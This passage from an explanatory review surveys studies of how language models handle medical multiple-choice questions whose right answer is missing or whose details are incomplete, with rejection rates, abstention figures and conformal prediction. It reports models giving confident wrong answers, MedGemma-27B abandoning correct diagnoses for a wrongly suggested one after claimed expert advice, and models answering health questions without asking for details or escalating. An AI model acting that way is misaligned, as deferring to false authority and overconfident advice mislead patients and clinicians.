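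Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 of these questions and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. Some concern treatment or advice instead of diagnosis, such as their published example, where the original answer was "Reassurance".

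The researchers tested six models in March and April 2025, asking each to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell least, from 92.65% on the original questions to 83.82% on the changed ones. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 95.59% to 79.41%, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 80.88% to 42.65%. The other three models each got 18 to 25 fewer of the 68 questions right, but the paper's text and table don't match on which drop belongs to which model.

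Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions. For example, suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and the first is right. If "None of the other answers" replaces the first option, it should also get 50%, and the model should still choose it. A large drop in accuracy therefore suggests that the model was partly matching familiar answers to familiar questions.

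However, "None of the other answers" was the right answer to every changed question, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. The study therefore can't show how often a model would reject a list that does contain the right answer.

### How the wording of the rejection option matters

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of this test on 15 open models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The questions came from MedQA, from Indian medical entrance exams, and from difficult cases published by the JAMA journals. For each question, they varied the number of wrong options and replaced the right answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance".

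On the published cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time and GPT-4o chose it 30% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-5.2 chose the rejection option in only 25% of cases when it was worded "I don't know" and 20% when it was worded "I need assistance". The wrong options were the same each time, so the wording alone halved the rejection rate. These cases ask "What would you do next?", so the missing answer was usually an action rather than a disease.

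The only alternatives to "I don't know" were wrong answers, and a clinic would much prefer an imprecise rejection to any of those, even if the model had correctly ruled out every option and "I don't know" was therefore inaccurate.

In another version, the models could choose either "None of the above" or "I don't know". They chose "I don't know" an average of only 5% to 9% of the time across the three question sets, and chose a wrong option 52% to 71% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases.

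Guo and colleagues measure how often a model picks the right answer when it is present and how often it rejects the options when the right answer is missing. They call the first rate minus the second the "humility deficit". The deficit was positive for the models they tested and generally grew with model size within a family, for example from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest.

The deficit can grow with model size even if larger models reject more often. Suppose a small model has 35% accuracy and a 20% rejection rate, and a large one has 80% and 40%. The large model rejects twice as often, but its deficit is 40 points instead of 15. The growing deficit shows that accuracy improves faster than rejection as models grow. Similarly, the top three algorithms in the ISIC results were better than average at naming known lesions but worse than average at rejecting unknown ones.

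Adding wrong options also lowered the rejection rate more than it lowered accuracy. For GPT-5.2, the drop per added option was three to four times as large. A new wrong option has to look better than the right answer to cause a mistake when that answer is present, but only has to look plausible when it is absent.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning helped a little. It raised the average rejection rate by 8.5 points on the entrance-exam questions, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the published cases. It changed average accuracy by less than one point on the two sets of exam questions and lowered it by 2.0 points on the published cases. All six models in the 2025 study had the same instruction, so the better results of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini may come more from being trained to reason than from the prompt.

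### Results for newer models

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) later tested five models with a design that closes the gap in the 68-question study, which two of the same researchers had worked on. It mixed 250 intact MedQA questions with 250 whose right answer had been removed. The models could always decline to choose, and the prompt didn't tell them how many questions had no right answer. A second, more cautious prompt told them to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

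The table gives the share of unanswerable questions for which each model chose a listed answer. This corresponds to a classifier's false acceptance rate. The experiments ran between November 2025 and April 2026.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

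The cautious prompt works like a stricter threshold. Across the models other than Grok 3, it lowered the error on these questions by an average of about 18 points, while accuracy on intact questions from MedQA and a similar African exam set fell by only 1.0 point. Grok 3 improved most but lost more accuracy on intact questions.

These error rates are probably somewhat too high. Handler and colleagues describe no clinician check of the changed questions, and in the 2025 study only 68 of 100 questions passed such a check. Even on the generous assumption that 32% of the unchecked questions still had a defensible answer and a model always chose it, the error on the remaining questions would be about 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72% for Claude Opus 4.7 with the ordinary prompt.

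*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the newest model with detailed figures. The test used MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 exam questions that all include the options "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". GPT-6 Sol chose "None of the above" for 73.9% of the 115 questions where that was the correct answer, but chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the 162 questions where that was correct.

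Of the 162 questions, 100 are about an organ that doesn't exist, which is the closest any of these tests comes to a condition the model was never trained on. GPT-6 Sol answered "I don't know" to 8.6% of the 162, or 14 questions, so it gave that answer to at most 14 of the 100. It may have chosen "None of the above" for some of the others, which would also have been safe.

A fictional organ is an imperfect substitute for a new disease because its name should look suspicious, while a patient with a new disease may have ordinary symptoms that partly fit several familiar diagnoses.

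By these counts, about three quarters of GPT-6 Sol's 237 errors were on questions with no right answer among the medical options. Its stated confidence was at least 90% for 180 of its wrong answers, so rejecting answers below 90% would have missed most of the errors.

The same study tested Jev, a model released in September 2026 that picks from a list its user supplies and returns a probability for each option. The user can change the list at any time, but Jev can't answer outside it, so it has the same limitation as a closed-set classifier. It chose "I don't know" for 10.5% of the 162 questions.

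Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, compared two versions of Jev with 21 other models, all answering without visible reasoning. They replaced the right answer with "none of the above" in 2,382 clinical questions, and separately scored each model on the questions it had answered correctly before the change. This helps distinguish a failure to reject from a lack of medical knowledge. Most models, including some of the most accurate, had trouble recognising that the right answer was missing.

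Medical questions may also be harder to reject than others. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the answers to several questions into one list and removes some of the right ones, so some questions have no correct option. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the eleven models tested, still chose an answer for 17% of these questions on a reading test and 54% on a medical exam with images. Part of this gap must come from the medical questions being harder to answer, because a model has to work out the right answer to detect that it is missing from the list.

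### When the question lacks information

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAbstain, a test that keeps the right answer among the options but removes details needed to reach it. GPT-4.1-mini was used to find and delete those details. For example, if a question about chest pain omits the heart tracing result, a heart attack may still be on the list, but nobody can choose it with confidence. The right response is to obtain the tracing, and rejecting the whole list would be a mistake. A good score on MedAbstain therefore wouldn't show that a model can detect a missing or unknown disease.

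They created four versions of each question, with or without the deleted details and with or without an option to abstain. To measure uncertainty, they used conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. The two-disease rejection method of Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues belongs to the same family. It works in three steps:

1. Set aside 30% of the questions for calibration. For each, compute the score 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer.
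2. Find the cut-off q that about 90% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose score is at most q:

C(x) = all options y for which 1 − p(y) ≤ q

Suppose q is 0.9, so the set keeps every option with a probability of at least 10%. If the model gives four diagnoses 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, the set contains the first three. If it gives one diagnosis 97%, the set contains only that one. A larger set means more uncertainty.

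Machcha and colleagues also used a version that scores each diagnosis by adding its probability to those of all the more probable diagnoses. The four diagnoses then score 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00, and a cut-off of 0.9 keeps only the first two.

The method guarantees that the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, provided that new questions come from the same population as the calibration questions. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but not if the right answer isn't an option. For the lymphoma patient, the set might contain only eczema, which would look like certainty. Conformal prediction can indicate uncertainty among the listed diseases, but it can't by itself indicate that the list is incomplete.

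Offering an option to abstain increased the models' uncertainty much more than deleting details did. Some of this increase may be arithmetic, because adding an option can produce a larger set. Few-shot examples, step-by-step reasoning and larger models brought little or no consistent improvement in abstention. Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their built-in reasoning turned on.

Human reviewers checked a sample of the incomplete questions and judged abstention appropriate in 77.55% of them. The model abstained in only 13.16% of those cases, although 71.43% of its abstentions were appropriate. These percentages would fit a sample of just 49 questions, with abstention appropriate for 38 and the model abstaining on 7, including 5 of the 38. If the sample was that small, the rate is clearly low, but 13.16% is only a rough estimate of it.

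*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of test by giving them different correct options. The correct option is "None of the other answers is correct" when the answer is missing, and "There is not enough information to answer this question" when patient details are missing.

Missing information is normal at the start of a consultation. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models the facts of each case in stages and told them to wait until they had enough to answer. More than 55% of answers came within the first two stages. Accuracy mostly recovered when the question was held back until the end, so at least some errors came from answering too early rather than from a lack of knowledge.

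### Diagnosis without a list

A model that can reply freely isn't limited to an incomplete list, so it could diagnose the lymphoma directly. But it also loses the help that a list provides. In *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), seven models diagnosed 1,035 cases with and without answer options, averaging 76.9% accuracy with options and 57.0% without. GPT-5-mini correctly diagnosed all 99 cases in one set of skin conditions with options, but 84.8% of them without.

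Even the lower figure may be too high. GPT-5-mini also judged whether free answers matched the options, and two doctors who reviewed a sample confirmed only 69% of the matches it had accepted. But the scoring may also make the figure too low, because it counts a reasonable diagnosis as wrong if it matches none of the original options.

Fang and colleagues then allowed the models to abstain and, after the first diagnosis, told them that several experienced clinicians favoured a particular disease, which was wrong. The table shows results for four of the models. The number of wrong answers before the advice is the total minus correct answers and abstentions.

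| Model | Correct before advice | Wrong before advice | Abstained before advice | Correct after advice | Abstained after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.9% | 21.8% | 5.3% | 58.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.2% | 39.3% | 4.5% | 50.2% | 3.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 61.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% | 25.0% | 13.1% |
| Med42-70B | 58.4% | 41.4% | 0.2% | 20.1% | 8.3% |

The models in this study rarely withheld a diagnosis, even when they were wrong. But every case had an answer that the full evidence supported, and the prompt included an instruction not to abstain just because a case was difficult. Low abstention is therefore not a failure in itself, and the study doesn't test unknown conditions.

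The misleading advice works like an option list that contains only one disease, which is wrong. When MedGemma-27B dropped a correct diagnosis, it switched to a wrong one 320 times and abstained 77 times, and 97% of the new wrong diagnoses were the suggested disease. The clinicians' authority accounts for part of this, because the same suggestion had much less effect when it came from neighbours without medical training. Deferring to several experts is sometimes reasonable, but here they offered no new evidence.

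Handler and colleagues also tested their five models on open-ended health conversations. Some questions, such as one from a patient who mentioned only recurrent hand tremors, lacked necessary details but showed no sign of danger. The models answered 73% to 96% of these without first asking for more information. When the missing details could have concealed an emergency, the models gave advice without appropriate escalation in only 5% to 36% of cases.

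GPT-5.4 was one of the five models tested and also the main judge of the answers. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, mostly agreed with it but was also one of the models tested. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* reports that the choice of judge can change how safe a model appears.

### Does exam wording explain the drop?

A language model trained on many multiple-choice questions may have learned that one of the listed answers is right, in which case the drop might reveal little about its clinical judgement.

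This expectation can change which answer is rational. Suppose a patient's findings are five times as likely with a disease missing from the list as with the best of three listed diseases, and the listed diseases are equally common. If the right answer is missing from half of all questions, the odds favour "none of the above" by 15 to 1. If it is missing from only 1 in 20, the best listed disease is slightly more likely. The earlier calculation, which gives "none" the full probability of the answer it replaces, doesn't account for this habit of exam writers.

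The results for DeepSeek R1 suggest that format matters a great deal. In the 2025 study, it correctly chose "None of the other answers" for 84% of the questions. The later study had no "none" option, so a model of the same name had to decline by leaving its choice blank and giving a reason code. It declined to choose in only 22% of the unanswerable questions. The questions and prompts also differed between the studies, and the version of the model may have too.

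Warnings in the prompt also affect how often a model abstains. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite results for the older GPT-4o, which answered "I don't know" to 3.7% of the questions where that was the appropriate answer when given an ordinary prompt, and to 44–52% when the prompt included a warning. A higher rate doesn't always mean better judgement, though. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the prompt itself can cause some abstentions.

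Test-taking shortcuts may also have inflated the original scores. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that some models answered more than 50% of four-option medical questions correctly with the question hidden, where random guessing would score 25%. They must have used patterns in the options. Removing the right option removes those clues, so accuracy would fall even if the models' medical knowledge were unchanged.

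But wording doesn't explain everything. Even when the cautious prompt told the models to abstain if in doubt, four of the five chose a listed answer for 42% to 65% of the unanswerable questions. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) presented abstention as a safety decision with clinical consequences, and the models still rarely chose it, even when the question was hidden. In the open-ended conversations, which had no answer options, the models usually answered without asking for missing details.

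The objection therefore applies most to the size of the drop. Each test measures a model's rejection rate with a particular prompt and set of options, and different wording could easily double or halve that rate. Whatever its cause, the failure would still matter in clinical software that uses a similar format.

Doctors may share this weakness to some extent. The dermatologists who viewed the ISIC images rejected only 26% of the unknown lesions when they had to choose from a list. The three main studies that removed correct answers didn't test doctors on the changed questions, so they can't show how much worse the models are than doctors at rejecting an incomplete list.
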